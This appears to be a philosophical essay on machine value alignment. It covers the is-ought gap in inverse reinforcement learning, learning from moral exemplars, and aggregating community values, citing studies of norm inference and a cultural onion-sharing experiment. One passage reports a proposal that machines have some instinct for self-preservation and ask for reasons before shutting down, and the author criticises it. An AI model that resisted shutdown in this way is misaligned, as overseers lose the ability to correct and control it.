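Without the middle line, the conclusion does not follow, because what most drivers do does not establish what a car ought to do. Kim and colleagues accept that a premise of this kind can connect the two, but it is itself a claim about what ought to be, and they ask what facts could justify it. If the justification is another fact about people, such as that most of them want machines to act as they do, that fact also needs a premise linking it to what ought to be. If the justification is a moral principle, then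 the standard is that principle rather than the driving data.

Kim and colleagues (2018) add two objections to the bridging premise itself. The first is that most people cheat a little, so machines that copied them would do harm. The second is that the premise is self-defeating, because people don't want to have all the values they observe in one another.

Both objections work if "our values" means whatever our conduct suggests, but they are much weaker if it means what we would endorse on reflection, since most people who cheat a little would not endorse cheating. On this second reading, though, the first line of the argument is too weak to support any conclusion about the car, because a record of how people drive does not establish what they would endorse.

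Even a perfect record of the trade-offs drivers endorse would not show which trade-offs are right, because a driver's willingness to stand by a trade-off after informed reflection is still a fact about the driver. A manufacturer needs to establish competence, endorsement and authority, and the is-ought argument is mainly an objection to the claim of authority.

The argument still applies if a designer chooses better people to watch. Kim and colleagues cite research on "bounded ethicality", the tendency of people to act against their own moral commitments without noticing, and add that professional ethicists' judgements are also biased. The designer also needs a standard for picking out good demonstrators, and learning that standard from the demonstrators would be circular.

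To keep the moral assumption small, a designer might assume only that people have a utility function, a single scale on which they rank outcomes, and use observation to fill in the numbers. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, replies that this "relocates" the gap, because the assumption is a moral commitment disguised as a modelling choice. He relies on Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. The charge seems too strong against a scientist who only wants to predict what people will do, but fair against a designer who then tells a machine to maximise the inferred utility function. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* similarly argues that inferring preferences from behaviour requires "normative assumptions" that no observation can supply.

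### Principles that observation can test

Kim and colleagues propose using ethical principles to determine what must be true for an action to be right, and then using observation to check whether it is true. They call the statement to be checked a test proposition.

One of their principles, generalisation, requires that an agent's reasons for an action would still hold if everyone with the same reasons acted in the same way. Take an ambulance driver who uses the siren and lights whenever they would shorten the trip. Let $C(a)$ mean that driver $a$ would arrive sooner with the siren, and let $A(a)$ mean that $a$ uses it. The test proposition is

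$$\Diamond_a P\Big(\forall x\,\big(C(x)\Rightarrow_x A(x)\big)\wedge C(a)\wedge A(a)\Big).$$

Here $\Diamond_a$ means "$a$ can rationally believe that", $P$ means "it is physically possible that", and $C(x)\Rightarrow_x A(x)$ means that $x$ treats $C$ as a good enough reason for $A$. In words, the driver must be able to rationally believe that the siren would still save time if every ambulance used it on every trip where it helped, including the trip back from lunch.

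If research shows that other motorists would soon learn to ignore sirens, the proposition is false and the driver's policy is unethical. A policy of using the siren only when a patient is in danger would probably pass, because motorists already give way under roughly that policy. An IRL system that watched crews misuse the siren would correctly learn that they like to arrive early, but its data would not show that the lunch trip was an abuse.

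People's moral opinions can also matter to the test. In some places, drivers think it wrong to push into a stream of traffic without waiting for a gap, while in others everyone expects it and makes room. Kim and colleagues would have a car's designers find out which view is held locally, because pushing in where nobody expects it causes accidents. The designers would use local opinion to predict what will happen, and the principle about causing harm would stay the same everywhere.

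### A shopper who steals when it pays

Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, illustrate the danger of learning from the wrong agent with a small model of a shop. An agent with 50 dollars sees a trinket that costs 30 and is worth 60 to it. It can buy the trinket, steal it or leave. A thief whom the shop catches pays a penalty of 100. Let $p$ be the chance of getting caught, and ignore a tiny penalty for time spent in the shop. Then

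$$\text{buy: } 60-30=30, \qquad \text{steal: } 60-100p.$$

Stealing is better whenever $p$ is below 30%. (The rewards Arnold and colleagues list let a caught thief keep the trinket. If the shop took it back, stealing would be worth $60-160p$ and would be better only when $p$ is below about 19%.) An agent that maximises this reward in a badly guarded shop will steal, and Arnold and colleagues conclude that an IRL system that learns from it will steal too. They did not run the experiment, but there is little to dispute, since the thief is a competent expert and the learner has inferred its reward correctly.

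The same model also shows how good conduct can mislead. In a shop where $p$ is 50%, stealing is worth only 10, so the agent buys the trinket and looks like any honest customer. An honest shopper might have the same reward except for an extra dislike of stealing, worth $h$, and would buy whenever $h$ is greater than $30-100p$. At $p=50\%$ that is true even if $h$ is zero, so an observer learns nothing about honesty from the purchase, whereas at $p=5\%$ a purchase shows that $h$ is at least 25.

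Behaviour can reveal honesty if the observer sees people in situations where they could gain by being dishonest. But an observer who establishes that $h$ is at least 25 has learned how much a shopper cares about not stealing, and can't tell from the data whether 25 is enough.

### Reasons, and rules with a memory

Arnold and colleagues' deeper objection is that we judge people by more than their actions. We also consider their intentions, their reasons, the norms they were following and what they would have done in other circumstances. Someone who opens a fire hydrant may be putting out a fire or cooling children in a heat wave, and during a drought either use may break the rules on water. Different actions can also follow the same norm, as when one person calls a nurse for a patient in pain and another rushes over to hold the patient's hand. Arnold and colleagues argue that a machine that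 lives among people must be able to give its reasons and accept correction.

Some of this is overstated as an objection to IRL, which is designed to infer purposes from actions. An observer who sees the hydrant closed once the fire is out has good evidence of why someone opened it. The objection about norms over time is stronger, because Arnold and colleagues prove it.

Standard IRL infers a reward that depends on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state. For any such reward, some fixed rule that depends only on the current state is optimal. Many obligations also depend on the past. Kasenberg (2017), in *AI Ethics*, gives the example of rent. Whether you have to pay today depends on whether you have already paid this month.

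The structure in the proof is like a shuttle bus that runs between two ends of a street, with one stop in the middle. At the middle stop, the bus should always continue in the direction it was travelling. If the state records only where the bus is, a fixed rule always sends it from the middle to the same end, so it never reaches the other end again. A rule that picks the direction by coin toss is wrong half the time. The zero reward permits correct driving only because it permits any behaviour.

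Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tested the problem in a simulation of a care robot. The robot should give care if and only if the patient's most recent signal was consent. At each step the patient gives consent with probability 0.1 and withdraws it with the same probability, and the state shows a signal only at the moment it occurs. In each of 500 trials, an IRL system saw 30 demonstrations of perfect behaviour, each 30 steps long. In every trial, it then acted wrongly in 30% to 70% of steps, roughly the error rate of choosing by coin flip.

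The patient's current wishes could be added to the state, but Kasenberg and colleagues reply that a designer who knows which part of the past to record practically knows the norm already. Recording the whole past would not help either, because the robot would never be in the same state twice. They concede that a system could learn what to remember, perhaps with a recurrent neural network, so the failure applies to the standard form of IRL but not to every way of learning from behaviour.

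Their own alternative, norm inference, searches for a rule in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "next" and "until". To score a candidate rule, the program counts how many steps it would have to delete from a record of behaviour for the rest to obey the rule, with later steps counting less. It does this for the demonstrations and for random behaviour, and subtracts:

$$\text{score} = \text{violations}_{\text{demonstrated}} - \text{violations}_{\text{random}}.$$

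Lower scores are better. A rule that nobody could break scores zero, so the search ranks it below rules that the demonstrator obeys and a random agent would break. The search also favours short rules.

The comparison with IRL is incomplete because Kasenberg and colleagues did not test norm inference on the task that IRL failed. They say that norm inference could find the consent rule "in principle" but would take a long time. They instead tested it on a 4-by-4 grid where the demonstrator followed random rewards and no norm. In many of the 50 trials, a learner that followed the inferred norms earned about as much as the demonstrator, which is encouraging.

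Norm inference does not cross the is-ought gap either. It might learn the rule "never pay when nobody is watching" from the thief. Its advantage is that a person could read this rule and reject it, whereas a reward function would encode the same disposition as numbers.

### Principles need a defence too

Anyone who rejects "machines ought to have our values" for lack of a justification has to justify whatever they put in its place. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they do not try to defend the principles they chose, and one of their own cases shows why a defence is needed. In it, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car while another driver follows close behind. The autonomy principle, which forbids actions that are inconsistent with other people's ethical plans, requires the driver in front to brake. Failing to brake is inconsistent with the pedestrian's plans because the car will hit the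 pedestrian. Braking is consistent with the following driver's plans because a collision might not happen, "even if this is improbable".

By this reasoning, a 99% chance of killing the driver behind would make no difference, as long as that driver could possibly escape. Many people would reject a principle with that consequence. The driver who weighs seconds against risk at least takes probabilities into account.

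Other proposals also leave open which values a machine should follow. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, agree that watching people may align a machine with human habits without making it ethical. They add a separate ethical reward that takes priority over the machine's task. In their example, an agent on its way to work finds rubbish in its path and has to learn to carry it to a bin instead of throwing it at a passer-by. But their method takes the value of civility as an input, and they leave others to decide which values to use. Spizzirri thinks written principles also fail when they conflict, because an instruction to be helpful and harmless does not resolve the conflict between the two. Gabriel asks who has the right to select the principles.

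This reply shows that the need for a justification is not by itself a reason to prefer written principles to demonstrations, but it does not make conduct a moral standard. Written principles also have one practical advantage, because a reader can find the flaw in the braking case in a few minutes, while the same flaw might go unnoticed in the weights of a learned reward.

The reply also suggests a more modest bridging premise, such as "cars on this road ought to give way as licensed drivers here do". This is far easier to defend than "machines ought to have our values", because its defenders can cite traffic law and the driving test. The is-ought argument is no objection to a bridging premise that someone has justified, and it is a problem mainly when a designer wants one premise to cover all human conduct.

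### Behaviour as evidence

Singer's formulation is about valid arguments, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion. Most of what we know rests on weaker support. *Is, Ought, and the Regress Argument* denies that the gap implies that non-moral beliefs cannot justify moral ones by themselves. In *What Kind of Is-Ought Gap is There and What Kind Ought There Be?*, Magnus and a co-author compare the gap with the problem of induction. Scientists learn from observations even though no set of observations logically guarantees a scientific law.

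If that is right, the conduct of experienced nurses could be good evidence, though not proof, of how to treat frightened patients. We would still need a reason to think that nurses tend to get this right, and that reason will include moral judgements, such as that sparing people needless fear is good. But these judgements are much less controversial than a complete moral theory, and we can then learn details from the nurses' conduct that nobody has written down.

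Some theories of value offer a more direct connection by holding that what is good for a person depends on what that person would want if well informed and thinking clearly. Philosophy Now's *Hume on Is and Ought* notes that "Fritz is a bachelor" does not imply "Fritz has no wife" by logic alone, but does once we add what "bachelor" means. In the same way, if "good for Fritz" meant "what Fritz would want if fully informed", facts about his informed wants would settle what is good for him.

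On such a view, behaviour is indirect evidence of value. An observer who knows that a driver overestimated the risk at the crossing can allow for the mistake and infer what the driver would want if they knew the true risk. That inference may go wrong, and Gabriel notes that the "corrective lens" it requires takes us beyond what we observe, but anyone who holds this view still has good reason to study behaviour.

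The reply works best for private matters, such as Alice's lunch or the smoker's wish to quit. It works much less well for conduct towards other people. As Gabriel points out, Hume thought that someone could be fully informed, reason soundly and still have any aim, including harming others. The driver who knows the risk and calmly treats a stranger's injury as equal to 20,000 seconds has no false belief to correct. The blog post *Singer's Unstable Metaethics*, about the ethicist Peter Singer (not the Singer quoted above), raises a similar difficulty. If people's reasons come only from their own desires, most people have no sufficient reason to give away a large part of their income, even though Peter Singer says they are obliged to.

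A defender could make value depend on everyone's informed attitudes, including the pedestrian's, but this brings back the problem of weighing one person's preferences against another's. Gabriel doubts that designers should wait for philosophers to settle such matters. He would look for a fair way to choose principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. Endorsement is also a fact about people's attitudes, but designers would have to ask people what they endorse, because their driving would not reveal it.

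## The case for learning from moral exemplars

Gabriel argued that nobody can choose whom a machine should watch without first making a moral judgement. Some philosophers and engineers accept this and think designers should make the judgement openly. They propose that machines learn from moral exemplars, a few people whom the designers choose because they are good. A sound choice would settle the questions of both endorsement and authority, because good people act on values that they would stand by and that are a fit standard for others.

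### What a kind person notices

The idea of learning from moral exemplars comes from virtue ethics, which starts from what a good person is like instead of from rules or consequences. In Aristotle's version, the right act is what a person with practical wisdom would do. Practical wisdom is the ability to judge particular situations well, and people acquire it through experience. *The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) quotes Aristotle's advice to heed experienced people's opinions even when those people cannot prove them.

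McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to what a situation requires, rather like a perceptual capacity. Suppose a patient's worried brother asks a nurse to show him the patient's records. Refusing will upset him, but a kind nurse can see that the patient's right to privacy matters more here. Because kindness depends on recognising when such rights matter, McDowell concludes that nobody can fully have one virtue without having them all. If so, a designer could not build a good machine by having it learn kindness from one demonstrator and fairness from another.

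McDowell also thinks that nobody can write this sensitivity down as a set of rules. However subtle the rules are, applying them mechanically will sometimes seem wrong even to the person who wrote them. Yet pupils learn to handle new cases after seeing a few examples and hearing some explanation of why each was the right thing to do. This is a strong reason to teach by example, because it implies that even cleverer designers could not replace the examples with rules.

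However, McDowell's explanation of how pupils manage this gives some reason to doubt that a machine could. He borrows Wittgenstein's case of a pupil learning to add 2 who, on reaching 1000, continues with 1004 and 1008. What the pupil wrote up to 1000 fits both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000, then add 4". IRL has the same difficulty with the driver at the crossing. McDowell thinks people continue in the same way because they share a human nature and a way of life, including a sense of what is similar to what. A few demonstrations do not supply that background. A system that has first learned from a great deal of human writing may have picked up much of it, but this needs to be tested by experiment.

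His account also conflicts with any reward function that adds up weighted features. McDowell says that when a courageous person stays to help, the danger is "silenced", meaning that it gives the person no reason to leave, not even an outweighed one. Someone who feels the pull of the danger and overcomes it has only self-control. Both people stay, so an observer cannot tell them apart by their actions, but a learner that uses a weighted sum will treat the danger as outweighed in both cases. If the learner treats one injury as equal to 30,000 seconds of delay, it will accept a 1-in-1,000 risk of injuring someone to avoid a delay of 31 seconds. A good driver who sees a child in the road would not accept that risk, however long the delay. McDowell's view is convincing for the child in the road but less so for very small risks, which anyone who drives at all has to accept.

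### Persons like that

Designers who want to learn from good people must first identify them. Zagzebski (2010), in *Exemplarist Virtue Theory*, argues that we can do this without first having a theory of what goodness is. She starts with a theory of how words refer to things, which the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed. People could talk about gold for thousands of years before anyone knew its atomic structure because "gold" means, roughly, whatever is the same element as *that*, where the speaker points to a sample. Scientists later discovered what makes the sample gold.

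Zagzebski proposes that we can define "good person" as we might define "gold", by pointing to examples. Good people are people like St Francis, Confucius or Jesus. We find these exemplars through admiration. First impressions can mislead, so she relies on admiration that survives reflection and other people's criticism. We can then study exemplars, through stories and psychological research, to learn what makes them good. The answer may surprise us, as the atomic structure of gold would have surprised a medieval goldsmith.

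Once we have our exemplars, Zagzebski defines the other moral terms by pointing to them:

- A virtue is a trait that we admire in such a person.
- A right act, in given circumstances, is what such a person would take the balance of reasons to favour.
- A duty is an act that such a person would feel guilty for not doing.
- A good state of affairs is one at which such people aim.
- A good life is one that such people desire.

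IRL is best suited to the fourth definition, because it infers what people are aiming at. It is less suited to the second and third, which depend on an exemplar's judgement and feelings. For example, an observer can't see the guilt an exemplar would feel about neglecting a duty if the exemplar never neglects one. Exemplarism therefore supports a machine that can also ask its exemplars questions more strongly than one that only watches them.

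The theory offers an answer to Kim and colleagues, who asked what could justify the premise that machines ought to have our values. An exemplarist needs only the narrower premise that we should be guided by people whom we admire on reflection. Zagzebski defends this premise by comparing admiration with eyesight and memory, which also come with no guarantee that they are trustworthy and which we can only use as conscientiously as possible. But she concedes that the comparison with gold fails in one respect. A whole community could be so wrong about whom to admire that its concept of goodness is mistaken, and she sees no similar danger with gold.

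In *Moral exemplars in theory and practice* (2013), Zagzebski also values admiration because it motivates people to become better. A machine doesn't need that motive, since its engineers can train it to imitate. It needs only a choice of whom to imitate, which admiration also provides.

### From admiration to algorithms

Berberich and Diepold propose using IRL to imitate moral exemplars. A machine would observe exemplars in many realistic situations and learn a reward from their behaviour. Other people's reactions to the machine's actions, and its own reflection on its past actions, would also help shape that reward.

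Berberich and Diepold's plan for the data is less faithful to the idea of exemplars, because it replaces a small group of good people with a large group of ordinary people on their best behaviour. They first consider accounts of historical figures, such as Plutarch's biographies, the Bible and reports about Muhammad, and suggest that each culture could democratically select its own exemplars. But they expect these records to be too small for robust learning, and the situations in them differ too much from modern life. So they suggest a modern "Plutarch", in which a crowd of volunteers would act out their responses to a set of test situations. They admit that the volunteers would be no better than people in general, but expect them to behave better than usual because they would know they were being recorded.

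The proposal can also fail if the system's features leave out something morally relevant. Berberich and Diepold rightly stress that much of moral life consists of noticing when a situation raises a moral question. Riding a bus usually doesn't, but it does once an elderly woman gets on and every seat is taken. An IRL system whose features record seats and passengers but not age or frailty could observe a saint giving up a seat a hundred times and wrongly infer that the saint prefers to stand. Berberich and Diepold suggest ways a machine might learn what to notice, but they did not build any part of the system.

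Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, did implement something, though on a very small scale. They translated Zagzebski's theory into formal logic and did not use IRL. Their starting point is a utility function $\mu$, which gives each state of the world a number at each moment. An event $e$ at time $t$ starts some states, $e_I$, and ends others, $e_T$. Its total utility up to a horizon $H$ is

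$$\nu(e,t)=\sum_{y=t+1}^{H}\Big(\sum_{f\in e_I}\mu(f,y)-\sum_{f\in e_T}\mu(f,y)\Big).$$

An agent admires another agent's action if the action pleases it and it believes the action's total utility is positive. Anyone the agent admires at least $n$ times becomes an exemplar for it. If the exemplar acts the same way in several situations, the agent infers a general trait and adopts it. For example, if an exemplar is honest with Jack and with Jill, the agent infers the trait of being honest with anyone.

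Whom an observer admires can depend on $\mu$. Suppose a seller tells a buyer that a watch is old. The buyer now knows the watch's condition, and the seller can no longer expect a high price. If the buyer's knowledge is worth 3 at each of the next four moments and the seller's expectation is worth 1, the total is $4\times(3-1)=8$, and the observer is pleased and admires the seller. If the two values are reversed, the total is $-8$ and the observer does not admire the seller. With the reversed values, a seller who restored the buyer's false belief could become the exemplar.

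Govindarajulu and colleagues say that future work must address where the utilities come from. This is a large gap, because the reason for learning from exemplars was that nobody could write down a good utility function. Starting from utilities also reverses Zagzebski's order, in which we admire people first and work out what is good from them. Govindarajulu and colleagues complain that the philosopher Thomas Hurka's account of virtue starts from given good and bad states, so its defenders must show how it differs from judging acts by their consequences. Their own definition of admiration seems open to the same complaint.

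In their simulation, a second agent watched a seller truthfully report that one item was new and another was old. The program then took 3.6 seconds to infer that the second agent should also answer truthfully about a further item. The programmers had specified in advance that the second agent regarded the seller as an exemplar, so the simulation tested the learning of a trait but not the choice of a teacher. The trait is a limited form of honesty, since it covers only true statements whose total utility is positive.

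Generalising from Jack and Jill to everyone is also the kind of step that worries McDowell. "Everyone" includes an attacker who asks where his victim is hiding, and a good person would not apply the rule to him.

### Who can recognise a good person?

In the simulation, the programmers chose the exemplar. A machine that had to choose its own would seem to need the moral knowledge it was supposed to get from the exemplar. The philosopher Cholbi argues that the conditions for being a moral expert depend on moral theory, which makes the choice harder. For example, a utilitarian might nominate someone who gives most of their income to distant strangers, while a critic of utilitarianism might nominate someone who gave up a career to care for a parent.

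An exemplarist can reply that it is easier to recognise a good person than to be one. Many people who would never dare to hide a fugitive can see the courage of someone who does. Not everybody has to be good at recognising exemplars, either. Putnam could talk about elm trees without being able to identify one, because other speakers could. A machine could likewise rely on people to point out the exemplars. This is a good answer in the machine's case, but it makes the choice of exemplars depend entirely on those people's judgement.

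It is hard to check that judgement. We can compare a weather forecaster's predictions with the weather, but we have no similar record of moral facts to compare with a person's moral opinions. The philosopher Sarah McGrath, interviewed by Pierson and Gibert in the podcast episode *Sarah McGrath*, thinks that there could in principle be moral experts but that identifying them is especially difficult. She describes a man who believes eating meat is wrong because his wife says so, even though it seems fine to him. This seems odd, but it would seem normal for him to trust her about which way to turn if she had a better sense of direction.

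*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the oddness of moral deference by comparing it with deferring to someone no better placed to judge than you are. On this explanation, a machine that defers to people need not be odd, because a machine without moral judgement is not their equal. But a designer who defers to an exemplar seems more like the husband, and so does a customer who has to live with the designer's choice.

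McGrath draws a stronger conclusion about moral disagreement. According to the Prindle Institute's *What Should You Do in the Face of Moral Disagreement?*, she argues that because we can't independently identify the better moral judges, we should treat other people as our equals in moral matters. That would leave a designer with no good reason to prefer one side's exemplars on a controversial question. Ben Sherman replies in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* that people sometimes have grounds for thinking their opponents are more likely to be wrong, and gives marriage equality and gender equality as examples.

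Exemplarists could use Sherman's reply to defend particular choices. They could also look at what happens to people who take a supposed exemplar's advice. If a mentor's pupils keep losing their friends and becoming cruel, something is probably wrong with the mentor. This evidence is not fully independent, because we have to know that cruelty is bad before we can count it against the mentor. It is also more useful for exposing frauds than for choosing between two decent people who disagree about eating meat.

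Moral philosophers are one candidate for the experts to learn from, but whether they have moral expertise is disputed. The ethicist Peter Singer has argued since the 1970s that they have an advantage, roughly because they are practised in moral argument and have time to think. Archard (2011), in *Why moral philosophers are not and should not be moral experts*, argues that they are not experts because moral theories ultimately rest on common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know how to use. He rejects several other common reasons for doubting their expertise, including the extreme disagreement among philosophers and the lack of a clear way to identify experts. Gordon (2014), in *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts!*, rejects Archard's argument from common-sense morality.

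This dispute is mainly about judgement, so its outcome matters little for IRL, which learns from conduct. There is some evidence that ethicists behave no better than anyone else, a point conceded even in a defence of philosophers' expertise on the Oxford University Press blog (2016). A good judge of other people's dilemmas might be worth consulting and still be a poor demonstrator. Zagzebski's exemplars qualify because of what we admire in them, and a philosophy degree is neither necessary nor sufficient.

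### Whom different people admire

Communities differ in whom they admire, and some honour the soldier who avenges an insult while others honour the person who lets it pass. Psychological research cited by Zagzebski also distinguishes between just, brave and caring exemplars. A machine that learned from a very just judge might therefore treat a frightened patient differently from one that learned from a very caring nurse.

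Exemplarists can point out that learning from exemplars is widespread. Govindarajulu and colleagues cite the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who finds exemplary persons at the centre of Confucian and Buddhist ethics as well as Aristotle's. Amy Olberding, in a comment on *NDPR Review of Amy Olbering's Moral Exemplars in the Analects*, describes her work as an exemplarist reading of the *Analects*, the collected teachings of Confucius. However, traditions that share this practice may still disagree about who the best people to learn from are.

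Berberich and Diepold would let each culture vote on whose exemplars its local machines should follow. This is a fair way to choose, but a vote counts how many people admire someone and cannot show that they are right to. Govindarajulu and colleagues' logic similarly defines someone as virtuous to degree $n$ if $n$ agents treat them as an exemplar, so a popular warlord could score higher than an obscure nurse.

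Zagzebski's better reply is that admiration can be mistaken and that we can educate it. A review on the Gifford Lectures website explains her view that emotions can fit or fail to fit their objects, so someone who is angry at being given a present has made a mistake. Admirers of the warlord may change their minds when they hear from his victims. A useful rule for designers is therefore to consult the people affected by an exemplar's conduct as well as the admirers. But correcting admiration this way takes time, and it may not bring everyone to the same view. *Review Essay Exemplarist Moral Theory* (2019) lists the fallibility of admiration and the difficulty of giving practical guidance among the theory's main challenges.

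### A saint's role and a robot's

Exemplars are difficult to use as practical guides partly because they are not in our position. Zagzebski concedes that no exemplar may ever have been in a given person's circumstances, and that being an exemplar may give someone reasons that an ordinary person does not have. A machine's position differs even more from an exemplar's. St Francis gave up his possessions, but a household robot has none, so if it copied him it would give away its owner's property.

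IRL is better than simple copying at letting a robot learn Francis's concern for the poor and pursue it in ways that suit a robot. But the robot also has to learn what its own role permits, which Francis never demonstrated. Zagzebski defines a right act by what an exemplar *would* judge in given circumstances, so we would have to ask what Francis would think right if he were a household robot, and the records of his life provide little evidence about that.

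Berberich and Diepold's discussion of courage shows the uncertainty in translating human virtues to machines. They compare switching off a machine to a noble death, which a courageous machine would accept when necessary. But they also think it should ask for reasons if, say, a child told it on a whim to shut down for good, and they see some value in giving it a balanced instinct for self-preservation. We admire people who value their own lives to the right degree, but that does not mean we should want a machine to hesitate when told to shut down, especially if its idea of a good reason may be wrong.

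Designers could reduce the problem by choosing exemplars who already do the job. A hospital that wanted a care robot could ask patients and staff which nurses they most admire, and record those nurses at work. This choice would be easier to defend than choosing a saint, because many people have seen the nurses with patients and can say what they did well. Even then, some of the nurses' best conduct might not suit a robot. If an admired nurse lets a dying patient's family stay past visiting hours, her colleagues may accept it because they have known her for years and can ask her about it the next morning, but they might reasonably want a robot to ask first.

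## The case for learning from a whole community

If a hospital trains a robot on demonstrations from its most admired nurses, the robot still learns from only a handful of people. Some researchers think no individual or small group should be the standard, however admirable. They think a machine should learn from everyone in a community, or from everyone its actions affect.

Learning from a whole community is appealing partly because it is fair. The way cars treat pedestrians matters to everybody on the street, so it seems wrong for a few drivers to decide it. Learning from more people may also improve accuracy. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time, an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem. But if each person has only a 40% chance, the majority will be right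 about 2% of the time, so the argument works only where people are right more often than not.

### Standing, measurement and aggregation

A designer who wants a machine to follow society's values has to decide whose values count, how to find out what they are and how to combine them. Gabriel, citing Seth Baum, calls these standing, measurement and aggregation. Baum thinks the designer can't avoid taking a moral position on them. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reports his view that any rule for combining people's values is a moral choice.

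A method that learns from behaviour gives standing only to the people who produce that behaviour, unless the designer does something to include others. For example, if a company records every car that drives through a village, the drivers supply all the data, even though the children who walk to school are most affected by the driving.

Measurement would be a problem even if the whole village drove. The driver who treats a pedestrian's injury as equal to 20,000 seconds of delay, but is appalled to hear it, has given the designer two different figures to choose between. The designer also has to compare one person's figures with another's. Measuring everything in seconds assumes that a second of delay is equally bad for everyone, but it is presumably worse for a surgeon on the way to an emergency than for someone out for a drive.

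The way a car combines different drivers' values can change what it does. Suppose three drivers treat an injury as equal to 10,000, 20,000 and 90,000 seconds of delay. The mean is 40,000 and the median is 20,000. Removing a 1-in-1,000 risk of injury is therefore worth 40 seconds by the mean but 20 by the median, so the car will accept a 30-second detour to remove that risk only if it uses the mean. Using the median matches what two of the three drivers would do, while using the mean gives more influence to the driver who cares most about avoiding injury, and the driving data can't show which is fairer.

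### What social choice theory offers

Social choice theory is the study of how to turn many people's views into a collective decision. Its best-known results are discouraging. Suppose three residents are deciding what to do about a dangerous street:

- Ana prefers speed bumps to a crossing, and a crossing to doing nothing.
- Ben prefers a crossing to doing nothing, and doing nothing to speed bumps.
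- Chloe prefers doing nothing to speed bumps, and speed bumps to a crossing.

Two of the three prefer bumps to a crossing, two prefer a crossing to nothing, and two prefer nothing to bumps, so for each option, a majority prefers one of the others.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem is not limited to majority voting. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent collective ranking while also meeting three conditions. The rule must respect unanimous preferences, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and not simply follow one person. Gabriel concludes that social choice theory cannot settle the deeper questions that Baum raises.

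Its supporters can accept that and still find it useful. The 2024 paper *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* points out that theorists since Arrow have studied how to combine grades, approvals, strengths of preference and judgements about whether a statement is true, as well as rankings. Ana might strongly want bumps while Chloe barely minds either way, and a rule that uses this information can sometimes escape the deadlock. The rule then has to compare the strength of Ana's feelings with Chloe's, which is Baum's problem of measurement again.

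Social choice theory can also expose bad rules. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys work on language models, which developers adjust using people's judgements of the models' answers. Researchers in this field specify the properties a fair rule should have, such as respecting unanimous preferences, then prove when a training method violates them. This seems to me the strongest argument for the theory.

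A system that fits one reward to many people's behaviour combines their values by some rule, whether or not its designers have examined that rule. Designers can borrow from the law, which has long dealt with people who must serve several others at once. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* suggests the duty of impartiality as a guide. Under that duty, a trustee managing one fund for a widow who needs income now and children who will inherit the rest may not simply favour the widow.

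Voting rules fit inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) less well than they fit elections, because people don't always act the way they would vote. For example, some of the people who speed past a school would vote for a speed camera there.

### One reward for everyone, or one for each community

A designer could learn a single reward from everybody or a separate reward for each community. If 95% of a town's residents follow one custom and 5% follow another, a single reward based on the average will be close to the majority's custom, and the minority will get machines suited to the majority. Separate rewards avoid this. The limiting case is Russell's proposal of a separate model for each person.

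Separate rewards work best when communities can act independently, as with what a household robot cooks or how formally it speaks. They don't help when people from two villages meet at the same crossing. If cars from one village give way to pedestrians and cars from the other don't, pedestrians need to know which rule applies, and somebody has to choose it.

### Sharing onions

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) argue for the separate approach in *Culturally-attuned AI*. They think an AI system could learn a community's values by observation, as a child does, and they tested the idea on real people.

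One study recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play an online cooking game. Two chefs work in separate halves of a kitchen, and each earns 10 points for every onion soup delivered in a 60-second round. The chef on the right has to walk much further to fetch onions. The chef on the left can help by leaving an onion on a bridge between the two halves, but this takes time away from making soup. Participants played on the left in rounds 1 and 3 and on the right in round 2. They did not know that the other chef was always a program. When the program played on the right, it called for help each time it passed the bridge empty-handed.

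In round 1, White participants shared an average of 0.14 onions per soup they delivered (SD 0.21), while Latino participants shared 0.24 (SD 0.28). Oliveira and colleagues had predicted a difference in this direction, because earlier researchers had described Latinos in the US as more collectivist on average.

They then cut the round 1 recordings into 2,958 short traces, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it in the pot or on the bridge. Of these traces, 476 (16%) ended at the bridge. An IRL program learned one reward from the White participants' traces and another from the Latino participants'. For comparison, it also learned one reward from the traces that ended in sharing and another from those that did not.

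Oliveira and colleagues compared the learned reward functions by dividing the average reward each gave to sharing an onion by the average it gave to cooking with one. The Latino-trained function had a higher ratio than the White-trained one, and both ratios lay between those of the two comparison cases. Without further training, the Latino-trained function also had the higher ratio in six new kitchen layouts, some of which made helping easier and some harder.

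The last test used a donation task instead of a kitchen. At each of 100 steps, an agent decides whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. Both spend an average of 1.2 units a step. The richer agent earns an average of about 1.25 and the poorer agent about 0.25, so the richer agent can only just support itself. It gets a reward of 1 for each step on which it has money, a penalty of 1 when its balance falls to zero, and a smaller reward for each step on which the other agent has money. That smaller reward was 0.08 for the White-trained agent and 0.27 for the Latino-trained agent, which donated more often.

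As a simplified example of how these weights affect donating, suppose that a donation would keep the poorer agent out of poverty for one step but might leave the donor with nothing for one step. A donor that runs out loses 2, the missed reward plus the penalty. Donating is therefore worthwhile for the White-trained agent if the added risk of running out is below 4%, and for the Latino-trained agent if it is below 13.5%.

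### What the onions can show

The experiment is good evidence that IRL can produce two different machines from two groups whose average behaviour differs, but much weaker evidence that the machines learned the values of two cultures.

The gap between the groups was 0.10 onions per soup, less than half of either group's standard deviation. The reported test result implies that group membership accounts for about 4% of the variation in sharing, and the rest lies within the groups. The Latino-trained agent would therefore often share much more or much less than the Latino customer using it would.

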